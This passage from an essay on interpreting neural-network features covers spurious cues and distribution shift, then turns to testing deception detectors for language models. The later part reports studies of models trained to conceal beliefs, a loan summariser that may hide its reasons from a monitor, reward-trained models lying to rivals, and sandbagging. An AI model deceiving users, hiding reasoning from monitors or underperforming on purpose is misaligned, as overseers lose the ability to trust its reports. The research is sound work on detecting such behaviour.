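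A network can have the correct bird feature and still misclassify the bird, as a small calculation shows. Let the bird feature be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let the background feature be +1 for water, −1 for land and 0 for grey. Suppose the last layer gives the bird a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 3, and a positive total means "waterbird". A waterbird on land scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the network classifies it as a landbird. On a grey background, the same bird scores 1 and the network classifies it correctly. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the real scores on Waterbirds were close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background.

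To fix this, they kept all the earlier layers and fit new weights for the last one, using a small set of photographs in which the background didn't predict the bird. In the calculation above, weights of 3 and 0 would correct every answer. Refitting the last layer matched or beat the best existing methods on several standard tests, with much less computation.

They also tried a harder case, in which they trained the network from scratch. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something more complicated, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. The bottom half determined the label, but in training the digit always agreed with it. When the halves disagreed in testing, the network classified images by the digit, and its worst-group accuracy was zero. Yet a probe fitted to its last layer of features, using images in which the digit didn't predict the label, could tell coats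 from dresses with high accuracy. When the bottom half showed cars and trucks, which are harder to tell apart, the probe did much worse unless the training data had included some images in which the digit and label disagreed.

An evaluator therefore can't infer from a wrong output that the network lacks the wanted concept, or that the feature for that concept made an error. She has to measure the feature itself. The cat with an elephant's skin, for example, may activate a feature for cat shapes even though the network classifies it as an elephant.

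Retraining the last layer is weaker evidence than the grey backgrounds, because the new layer is itself a probe, whereas the original network identified the birds on grey without any new weights. The evidence for the coats and dresses comes only from the probe, so by Harding's criteria the network may not have represented coats at all when it chose a label. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it could raise worst-group accuracy but left the network susceptible to spurious cues.

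### Judging an activation by the predictions that follow

The flashlight proposal, which a reader made in reply to Wentworth and Petersen, counts an activation as mistaken if and only if it causes bad predictions. The evaluator's wishes and the history of training don't matter. On this proposal, a concept is just a convenient label, and only the predictions someone makes with it can be right or wrong. If "horse" and "horse or cow at night" lead to the same predictions about everything, there is no further question about which one the observer had in mind.

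The proposal is easiest to test on a model that predicts what it will see next. Suppose the model receives video of a field at night, and F becomes active for 80 animals, of which 10 are horses and 70 are cows. Each time, a light then comes on. If the model gave a 95 per cent chance of seeing a mane each time, it was badly wrong about the cows, and "horse" is the better description of F. If it gave a 12.5 per cent chance (10 out of 80), its predictions accounted for the cows, and "horse or cow at night" is better. The evaluator should also check that lowering F's activity makes the model less confident of seeing a mane, since another feature may have caused those predictions. A considerable advantage of this test is that she can compare the predicted picture with the real one without first deciding what F means.

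As stated, though, the proposal is too strong in both directions. Someone may recognise a horse that isn't hungry and wrongly predict that it will take a carrot. Someone else may mistake a cow for a horse, predict only that it has four legs, and be right. Averaging over many predictions solves the first problem. The second is harder to solve, although the reader might reply that a mistake that could never affect any prediction isn't worth calling a mistake.

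A bad prediction may also originate after F, as it did for the waterbirds. For example, F might respond equally to horses and cows at night, and a later layer might wrongly treat every activation as a sign of a mane. If F's content depends on how later layers use it, then F misrepresented the cows, but if it depends on what activates F, the error is in the later layer. The test can show that the network made a mistake without showing which part is responsible.

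### What would settle a case

For the cows at night, an evaluator could photograph the same animals from the same positions while gradually increasing the light, and record F's activation and the network's label. If only the label is wrong in the dark, F has made no error. If F is also active in the dark but becomes inactive as each cow becomes clearer, and the network had confidently predicted a horse, then the views based on ideal conditions and on prediction both count the activation as an error. If F stays active in good light, its concept is broader than "horse". If F becomes inactive but the network's predictions had allowed for a cow all along, "horse or cow at night" is the better description.

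A watermark detector needs a different test, because better light won't remove the watermark. If F responds to clear photographs of watermarked boats but not to clear photographs of horses without watermarks, calling these results errors about horses would only express what the evaluator wanted F to detect. For an adversarial example, the relabelling experiment can show whether the altered pixels contain a useful cue. If the model also predicts how the animal would look from another angle, we could then check whether it predicts the appearance of a cat.

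Even all these tests may not settle whether a plain classifier with frozen weights has the concept "horse" and makes errors or has the concept "horse or cow at night", because it makes no predictions beyond the label that could distinguish the two.

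## How many shifts would be enough?

An evaluator can study which photographs activate F without deciding whether its responses to cows at night are errors. But she still has to decide how many kinds of photograph to test.

### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose only four properties of a photograph could affect F: a horse, a watermark, a meadow and a show-jumping hurdle. Each is present or absent, so there are 16 combinations. A yes-or-no rule assigns "active" or "inactive" to each combination.

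In the training photographs, the three cues appear whenever the horse does and only then, so each photograph has either all four properties or none. If F is active in the first case and inactive in the second, it could be active or inactive on each of the other 14 combinations, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 rules fit the photographs.

The evaluator now reverses one cue at a time. For the watermark, she tests a horse with a meadow and a hurdle but no watermark, and then a photograph with only a watermark. Doing this for all three cues adds six combinations. If F follows the horse every time, eight combinations remain untested and 2⁸ = 256 rules still fit the results.

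| Combinations tested so far | Number tested | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs only | 2 | 16,384 |
| Also each cue reversed on its own | 8 | 256 |
| Also each pair of cues reversed | 14 | 4 |
| Also all three cues reversed | 16 | 1 |

One of the 256 rules is "horse". Under another, F is inactive on a horse only when the watermark and the meadow are both missing, so no test of a single cue could reveal this.

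The number of combinations doubles with every extra cue. With 20 cues there are about 2.1 million, and the training photographs and single reversals cover 42 of them. The evaluator would also have to test F on about 300 photographs of each combination, and find no errors, to be 95 per cent confident that F errs on fewer than one in 100 photographs of that combination. That would take roughly 630 million photographs.

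### Simple rules and missing cues

Most of the 256 rules are so odd that few people would take them seriously. Suppose the evaluator considers only weighted votes with no negative weights and no ties. Each property counts for F's activity when present and against it when absent, and the larger total wins. Many different weights give the same responses, so only 12 distinct rules are left. F might follow one property, follow the majority of three, or count one property twice and the other three once each. There are four rules of each type, and all 12 fit the training photographs.

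Reversing each cue on its own eliminates only the three rules that follow a single cue. Suppose a rule gives the horse two votes and each of the three cues one. If only the watermark is missing, the vote is still four to one for "horse". If all three cues are missing, the vote is three to two against. A horse with none of the cues therefore eliminates this rule, along with every other rival to "horse".

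If the evaluator had allowed all yes-or-no rules, testing both combinations in which every cue opposes the horse would have reduced the number of possible rules only from 16,384 to 4,096. How much she learns from a shift depends on which rules she considers, so she needs evidence that F works like a weighted vote. Kirichenko and colleagues had such evidence for their bird classifier, because its scores were close to the sum of a bird score and a background score. A general preference for simplicity is a weaker reason to assume a weighted vote, because a watermark is simpler to detect than a horse.

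The count also leaves out any cue that nobody listed. Suppose one camera took all the horse photographs, in training and in testing, and left a faint trace on each. This fifth property raises the number of combinations to 32, so the evaluator's eight tests leave 2²⁴ rules (nearly 17 million) instead of 256. If she tested all 16 combinations on her list, she would believe that only one rule was left, when in fact 65,536 would remain. Boghossian's objections about endless lists and certification apply here too. She can reduce the problem by collecting photographs from many unrelated people, because their cameras will differ whether or not she has thought of cameras.

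### How many sources of data

Engineers can also use differences between data sources during training. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into "environments" by source, such as farm or hospital. Training then looks for measurements of the photographs for which the same final weights work best in every environment. If a watermark goes with horses 95 per cent of the time at one farm and 70 per cent at another, its best weight differs between them, so the method should reject it.

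Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, calculated how many environments would be enough in a simple model. Some cues relate to the label in the same way everywhere, while the relation between *d* other cues and the label changes between environments. Both kinds of cue follow bell-shaped distributions whose averages depend on the label. Each set of cue values produces a different photograph, and the engineer has unlimited data from each environment.

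If the photograph is a linear function of the cues, and the classifier uses linear measurements, the method succeeds when the number of environments *E* satisfies

> *E* > *d*,

apart from some special cases. With *d* environments or fewer, its best solution generally relies on changing cues. That solution also has a lower error in training than a classifier that ignores those cues, so the engineer would have no reason to suspect it.

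An example with two changing cues shows why. The table gives the average strength of each cue in photographs of horses at three farms. The averages for other animals are the same numbers with the opposite sign, and the spread around them is the same everywhere.

| Farm | Watermark | Meadow | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 |

With data from only A and B, the average of each cue differs between the farms, but the two averages add up to 3 at both. The best weight for the sum of the cues is also the same at both farms, so the method keeps the sum. Adding C exposes the problem because the averages there have a different total. A third farm with averages of 3 and 0 would not have helped, because the total would still have been 3.

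For 20 changing cues, 21 suitable environments would be enough, far fewer than two million combinations. But this result depends mostly on the linear assumption. For the non-linear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a classifier that ignores the changing cues on photographs like those in the training environments and uses them on all others. It satisfies the method's criterion almost perfectly, yet it is wrong nearly every time if the cues point the opposite way in a sufficiently different environment. This is a mathematical version of the disjunction problem, since the classifier tracks "horse" in familiar conditions and something else outside them.

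The bound concerns a training method, but an evaluator who tested F only at farms A and B could be misled in the same way. The bound may overstate how many environments are needed in practice. *Invariant Risk Minimization* reports that two environments were often enough in experiments, although it does not prove a guarantee for the non-linear case.

In later work, the number of environments needed depends on the classifiers under consideration. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) relates this number to a "domain shattering dimension", which roughly measures how freely those classifiers can succeed in some environments while failing in others. *Rural Readiness* (2026) covers the harder case where an adversary chooses the environments. It gives lower bounds on the data required and upper bounds that nearly match them, and it analyses how labelled examples from where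 the classifier will be used change the lower bounds.

### Correct labels from the wrong concepts

Even testing every combination may not be enough if the evaluator looks only at the final label. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studied systems in which a network extracts concepts from an image and a rule supplied by the engineers turns them into a label. Such systems are usually trained only to get the label right.

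One of Marconato and colleagues' examples is a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights will make the car stop in all the right places, even if the training data cover every situation. But if engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might not stop for pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning that the system does as well as possible on the training labels but its concepts are not the intended ones.

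They also show how to count the shortcuts. Let *g* be the true concepts in an image, α(*g*) the concepts that the network reports, and β the rule that turns concepts into a label. A way of reading the images fits the training data if

> β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the data.

One of these readings is intended, and the rest are shortcuts. The count assumes that each image determines its concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that the engineers' rule and list of concepts are correct. It covers only readings that always give the same answer for the same concepts.

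Suppose an image shows three switches, and the label is whether an odd number of them are on. There are eight settings, four for each label. For each setting, the network could output any of the four settings that give the correct label, so 4⁸ = 65,536 ways of matching actual settings to outputs fit the labels, and only one is intended. More data can't help, because the training data already include all eight settings.

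Restricting the network can help a great deal. If one small network reads each switch separately, it can do only four things: report the switch correctly, reverse it, always report "on" or always report "off". Only the first always gives the right label. Marconato and colleagues tested such restrictions on three types of system, using 30 runs of each that predicted the labels almost perfectly. On a task equivalent to the switches, every unrestricted run learned a shortcut. On the task of adding two handwritten digits, between 83 and 100 per cent of unrestricted runs did. No restricted run learned a shortcut on either task.

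The restriction was not enough when the training data covered only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. One type of system then scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits. Using the same concepts for a second task worked better. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) notes that nine pairs of digits add up to 10. If the system must also give their product, and it is 21, the digits can only be 3 and 7. In a small experiment, systems trained on sums alone scored close to zero on the digits, while those trained on both sums and products scored above 98. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* uses a less demanding remedy, a single labelled image of each digit.

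*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task allows shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no efficient method is likely to work for every task. Simplicity is also an unreliable guide to the intended concepts. In one digit task in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025), networks tended to merge several digits into one concept, which is simpler than the intended reading but wrong.

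*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) recommends that a system spread its confidence evenly among readings that the data can't distinguish. An evaluator could likewise report every description of F that is consistent with her test results, instead of choosing one. Unlike a training procedure that checks only labels, she can also measure F directly on photographs for which she knows whether there is a horse. This avoids reasoning shortcuts in the combinations she tests, but she still has to choose which combinations to test.

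### Equal scores and different networks

A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on ordinary test data but may differ elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a simulated epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus 1/*D*, where *D* is how long people stay infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day and an infectious period of 10 days give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so do a rate of 0.7 and a period of two days. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but at the peak about 30 per cent of the population would be infectious in the first case and under 5 per cent in the second.

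D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, which determines arbitrary details such as the starting weights. They then tested the copies on ordinary photographs, altered photographs, and ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
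|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs but differed noticeably on pixelated ones. Results on the different alterations were also only weakly related, so a copy that did comparatively well on pixelated images was not especially likely to do well on blurred ones. This makes it harder for an evaluator to use a few shifts as a stand-in for the rest. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in 100 versions of BERT. The versions' accuracy on an ordinary test of whether one sentence follows from another ranged only from 83.4 to 84.4 per cent, but it varied much more on tests designed to expose shortcuts.

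Networks trained on the same photographs and labels can respond differently to new photographs. A test result therefore applies to one trained network, and an evaluator should repeat the tests whenever engineers retrain it. These differences also make it harder to defend the view that training fixes what a network's features represent. A defender could reply that the features have the same function in each network and perform it with different success, but that would help little in predicting how any particular network behaves.

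### Shifts that leave the cue useful

A shift can also be too mild to expose a spurious cue. Suppose one classifier recognises horses by shape and is right 85 per cent of the time everywhere. Another follows the watermark, which agrees with the label in 95 per cent of the training photographs. At a new farm, the watermark agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time, so the watermark classifier's accuracy falls to 90 per cent but is still higher than the shape classifier's. The shape classifier would do better only at farms where the agreement is below 85 per cent.

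Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious cues. One sufficient condition, described in Salaudeen et al.'s *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, is that the correlation between the cue and the label reverses in the test data or its signal becomes weak enough. Under a suitable shift, the models with the highest ordinary accuracy no longer tend to have the highest accuracy on the shifted data. Salaudeen and colleagues found that this tendency persists in most of the leading shift datasets. Their audit included datasets from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). High scores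 on such datasets are therefore weak evidence that a model ignores spurious cues.

Averages can hide the problem even when a dataset contains suitable images. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched standard shift datasets for groups of similar images that don't follow the usual tendency, in which models with higher ordinary accuracy also do better on shifted images. They found groups on which these models did worse, and some of these groups contained over half of a dataset's shifted images.

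A stricter procedure is to test on a source that supplied no training data, as Zech and colleagues did with X-rays. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applied this test to a classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to detect malicious prompts. Its AUROC was above 0.99 on new prompts from its training datasets but 0.912 on datasets it had not seen. For one language model, the gap was 8.4 percentage points, and none of the standard remedies closed it. One remedy, removing the directions that identify the dataset, made the results worse, apparently because those directions overlap with the ones that identify malicious prompts.

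### One neuron on four collections of text

The sentences that most strongly activated the BERT neuron changed from song meanings to dates to people emptying their pockets. Further experiments by Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest caution in concluding from this that the neuron has several concepts.

They also tested random directions, and both annotators found a pattern in 82 per cent of the sets of sentences that most strongly activated one, compared with 80 per cent for neurons and 14 per cent for sentences chosen at random. BERT places similar sentences close together in its activity, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble one another. The four collections occupy different regions of that activity, so each has a different cluster at the far end. An evaluator could therefore find a clear pattern in each collection even if the neuron represented none of the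 concepts those patterns suggest.

Some patterns did hold across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences by a neuron's activity, divided them into five equal groups, and checked whether a given word became steadily more common or steadily less common from one group to the next. In the collection of novels, this happened for 27.0 per cent of the pairs of neurons and words. The share fell to 7.4 per cent when the pattern also had to appear in a set of Wikipedia passages, to 4.2 per cent when a second Wikipedia sample was added, and to 1.9 per cent when the Quora questions were added. Chance would give about 1.7 per cent in a single collection and almost nothing in all four, so some of these relations are probably general.

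An evaluator could also use figures like these to decide when to stop testing. If hardly any descriptions had failed on the fourth collection, there would be some reason to expect few failures on a similar fifth one. But more than half of the relations that had survived three collections failed on the fourth, so stopping after the fourth would have been premature.

### Testing only the conditions of use

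Defenders of shift tests can reply that nobody needs to rule out every description. Most of the combinations will never occur in front of the farmer's camera, so the evaluator needs to cover only the conditions in which people will use it. D'Amour and colleagues similarly recommend designing tests around each application's requirements instead of relying on a standard set.

This can be a very good reply for the farmer. Suppose the camera runs for several months, the farmer identifies every animal independently, and the evaluator tests F on a random sample of the photographs. The sample will contain cues roughly as often as they occur in the field, including cues that nobody has thought of, so the evaluator can estimate the rate of false alarms without listing any cues. Whether F would also respond to a watermarked boat doesn't matter to the farmer.

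*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets out three standard conditions for this kind of inference, each of which can fail on the farm. The model must be independent of the test data, the test cases must be independent draws from the same distribution as the cases of interest, and there must be enough test cases.

Independence fails if the evaluator uses the same photographs to choose F's threshold and to report its accuracy. The danger is greatest when the important cases are rare. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), researchers chose between corrected models by their validation scores, but these scores overestimated test performance and sometimes favoured the wrong settings. Some groups were so small that a model could do well by guessing two images correctly. A model that guesses at random has a one in four chance of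 getting both right, so a search through 20 such models would almost certainly find one that did.

The farmer can also learn little about missed horses in a month, because only 10 pass the camera. If F detects all 10, she can be 95 per cent confident only that it misses fewer than about 26 per cent of horses. The 1,000 cows give her a much better estimate of the false alarm rate.

The distribution may also change, for instance when snow covers the field or the farmer buys another breed of cattle. She can repeat the test after changes she notices. A filter for cyberattack requests is harder to test because attackers look for prompts it misses. Last month's prompts are therefore a poor sample of next month's, and a low average error rate offers little protection if attackers can find the exceptions. General-purpose language models have a similar problem even without attackers, since people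 keep finding new uses for them. Evaluators of probes meant to detect truth or deception may also lack trustworthy labels in the conditions that matter most.

Even a perfect sample from the farmer's field shows only how often F errs there. If the farmer lends the camera to a neighbour who keeps donkeys, the evaluator has no error rate for donkeys. She must either test F on them or predict its behaviour from a description of what it detects, such as "horse". The results from the first field may not show whether "horse" or "horse or donkey" is the right description.

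## Do the tests work for truth and deception?

An evaluator who tests a horse feature at night needs night photographs and someone who can tell her which animals are cows. Testing a lie detector on a language model is harder, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Williams and colleagues give the usual philosophical definitions. Lying is asserting something false that one doesn't believe, and deceiving is intentionally causing someone else to have a false belief. So a false answer may be a mistake, a joke or a line in a story rather than a lie, and a true answer can deceive by leaving something out.

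To label examples, the evaluator must first find out what the model takes to be true and, for deception, also what it is trying to achieve. She needs these labels both to fit a probe and to test it under distribution shift.

### Labelling a lie

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the labelled examples they need. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Much deceptive behaviour is simpler. For example, a dog that has learned only that whining opens the door may whine as if it needs the toilet and then play in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably following a habit rather than thinking about what the owner believes.

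The same doubt arises about a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began describing applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. It may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it may just have learned a habit of harsher wording.

Role-play causes a different problem, because a model that says something false in character may not be lying, just as an actor on stage isn't lying to the audience. Researchers often get models to deceive by giving them a part to play, such as a secret service agent who must conceal a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that prompt by describing its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story.

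A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, then its claim to be Qwen was false but sincere.

People usually infer beliefs from behaviour by assuming they know what the other party wants. A dog that wants food and runs to the kitchen probably thinks there is food in the kitchen. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its beliefs and its goals, and many combinations of the two fit the same answers. This is much like the disjunction problem, with "lying about X" and "honest, but with a changed belief about X" as the rival descriptions. In an ordinary conversation, the model also only produces text, so the evaluator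 can't catch it acting against its words.

### Models that act on a belief they deny

One remedy is to train a model to hold a belief and conceal it, then check that the belief affects what it does. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models of this kind at the UK's AI Security Institute. One was trained to assume that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form "allée" and cited the user's gender in its written reasoning. When asked directly whether the user was male or female, it answered that it had no information.

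Cooney and colleagues discarded examples in which the written reasoning showed no sign of the belief. Because they had trained the models on such reasoning, they also tested them on unfamiliar tasks in which gender mattered only indirectly. The models built on Qwen 3.5 used the trained gender in 60 per cent of these cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 in 78 per cent.

This is better evidence of belief than a false answer alone, but Cooney and colleagues point out that showing a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only build test cases from lies they can already detect. A detector's score on these models doesn't show how well it would detect lies that researchers have no other way to identify.

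They tried three detectors that don't read the written reasoning. The table compares the detectors' results on models prompted to lie with their results on the trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What the detector uses | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
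|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Activity while replying to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probe's AUROC on trained lies was 0.75, which means it scored a random lie above a random honest answer three times out of four, even though the balanced accuracy in the top row makes it look useless. Part of the failure therefore seems to come from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set so that the probe would flag 1 per cent of ordinary responses.

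The causes of the drop also differ between detectors. The probe in the top row did badly even when a prompt rather than training made the model keep the same secret about gender, so it may not work on this kind of lie at all. The "did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests training caused its drop. A separate language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained models, at 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had used that reasoning to choose the examples.

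### Fitting a probe on allies and testing it on rivals

Even with perfect labels, a researcher may not know what a probe has learned. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows this with a game in which the truth is always known. A system prompt, the text that sets up a conversation, gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

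| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe on ally trials only, because the model can be trusted there. A colleague uses the same trials to fit a probe for the prescribed answer. The two sets of labels agree on every trial, so the same fitting procedure produces the same weights. The ally trials therefore can't show whether the probe tracks truth or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement perfect aliasing. A watermark that appears with every horse in the training photographs creates the same ambiguity.

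On rival trials, every label that was 1 for truth is 0 for the prescribed answer, and the reverse. Take four rival trials. The probe scores the two whose true bit is 1 at 0.2 and 0.6, and the two whose true bit is 0 at 0.5 and 0.9. There are four ways to pair a 1 with a 0, and the 1 has the higher score in only one of them (0.6 against 0.5). The AUROC for truth is therefore 0.25. For the prescribed answer, the same four pairs count the other way round, which gives 0.75. In general,

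> AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth,

with a tie counting as half a success for each. This follows from the labels alone, whatever the model or the layer.

Jayabahu trained the language model Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave a false answer on every rival trial tested. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, across three training runs. By the equation above, its AUROC for the prescribed answer was 0.994. Jayabahu then fitted a new probe on ally and rival trials together, labelled with the true bit. Its AUROC for truth was 1.000 in all three runs, so the activity still contained information about the truth. The first probe's low score for truth therefore does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

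In these trials the model answered with one of two letters whose meanings changed at random, so neither probe could succeed just by detecting which letter came next. The new probe also does not seem to be the old one with its sign reversed. A reversed probe would rank the rival trials correctly but the ally trials wrongly, and in four reward-trained models the two probes' directions were well short of parallel (cosines of 0.53 to 0.59, where 1 or −1 would mean the same line). However, Jayabahu did not keep the new probe's scores on held-out ally trials, which would have shown directly whether it works for both kinds of user.

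Aliasing doesn't necessarily make a probe follow the prescribed answer. Two other models gave every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, and in those models the probes fitted on ally trials had AUROCs for truth of 0.815 and 0.969. The ally trials don't determine whether a particular probe follows the prescribed answer, so its behavior elsewhere has to be measured.

In another experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions about deceiving rivals, without changing its weights. When a new ally probe was fitted for each wording, the probes' AUROCs for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted under a reference wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both had been right on every held-out ally trial. Passing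 a test on ally trials therefore gives almost no evidence about which probe to trust on rival trials.

Jayabahu did not compare the two probes on equal numbers of examples. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial had about 700, against about 350 for the ally probe. More ally trials could not have removed the ambiguity, but they might have changed the direction that the fitting procedure happened to choose. Fitting on both kinds of trial also requires labelled examples of deception, which nobody has for a model that hasn't been caught deceiving.

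The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may only have read a stored copy of it. Jayabahu tried a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In one Gemma model, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a probe could read a stated bit by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, but no model in this version deceived rivals reliably.

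The result meets Harding's information criterion but not the use criterion, because adding the truth direction to the reward-trained Gemma model's activity made at most 2 of 1,000 rival answers truthful.

### A failed probe or missing information

A probe may score poorly on new data because the activity lacks the information or because the probe uses the wrong direction. To tell these apart, a researcher can fit a second probe on labelled examples from the new data. If the second probe scores well, the activity contains something that correlates with the labels, but a poor score is less conclusive because a different layer or type of probe might still succeed.

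Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, ran this check on Llama-3.1-8B by fitting a probe on role-play scenarios and testing it on other forms of deception. Its AUROC was 0.706 when the model reported to its manager after a chance to trade on inside information, and 0.606 for sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test. Probes fitted on the new data, but restricted to the 100 directions along which activity varied most in the role-play data, had AUROCs of at least 0.869, so those directions held information that the original probe had missed.

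Yoo and Skapars then searched those 100 directions for a small set on which a probe fitted only on role-play would transfer. The probe reached 0.929 on the insider-trading reports with about 15 directions, and 0.832 on sandbagging with about 14. These figures are upper bounds, because they chose the directions using labelled examples of the new deception. The directions that transferred were not the ones the original probe relied on most.

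To choose directions without such labels, they had a language model read the role-play examples at the two extremes of each direction and judge whether the contrast between them would carry over. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated directions scored 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, closing 78 per cent of the gap to the upper bound. On sandbagging it scored 0.662 and closed only 25 per cent of the gap. These results are encouraging for a method that needs no examples of the new deception, but they come from one model and one source of fitting data. Descriptions based on extreme examples can also mislead, as they did for the BERT neuron.

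Success with new labels also needs careful interpretation. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, fitted probes on a collection of everyday lies and tested them on cases where a model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. For Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an ordinary linear probe had AUROCs of 0.14 and 0.13 at two depths, far below chance. A probe fitted on half of the denial data and tested on the other half scored 0.94 and 0.95.

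Unlike the first probe, the second read the model's activity after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" It is fairer to compare the second probe with a third, which also read the activity after that question but was fitted on the everyday lies. The third probe scored 0.42 and 0.12, so most of the difference does seem to come from the fitting data. But every lie in the test set was a denial of knowledge, so a probe fitted and tested within that set could score 0.95 by detecting denials rather than lies.

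### Different kinds of lie

The everyday lies were fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. Moustafa and colleagues fitted separate probes on each type, and no type was consistently the best to fit on. At the shallower depth, fitting on fabrications worked best for one of the four test sets, exaggerations for another and omissions for a third. A mixture of all three was never the best. More varied data had helped Kramár and colleagues' probes for cyberattack requests, but adding kinds of lie did not produce a more general detector here.

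Probe accuracy also depends on whether the model was told to lie. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B either an instruction to deceive or a scenario with a motive for deceiving. Probes fitted on spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on instructed deception. Probes fitted on instructed deception reached at most 0.89 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.93 for probes fitted on spontaneous deception.

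The gap was much wider when the probes had to name the type of deception. Probes fitted on instructed cases recognised 99.5 per cent of honest answers in the spontaneous scenarios but identified only 16 per cent of fabrications and 39 per cent of omissions. This matters because developers would want to catch spontaneous lies, but instructed ones are far easier to collect. Some of the asymmetry may reflect differences in labelling. Luikham labelled instructed cases by the instruction, whereas a language model judged the spontaneous ones from their content.

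At the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins, even a probe fitted on spontaneous deception scored only 0.53, close to guessing. Yet the directions that Luikham calculated from activity at that position were the most effective at changing the model's behaviour. In spontaneous scenarios where the model had made something up, subtracting the direction calculated from spontaneous cases made 86 per cent of the answers honest, and subtracting the one calculated from instructed cases made 97 per cent honest. Random directions averaged 35 per cent. There were few such scenarios, but the difference is large. It suggests that researchers shouldn't dismiss a position because a probe fails there.

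### Flat-earthers and square brackets

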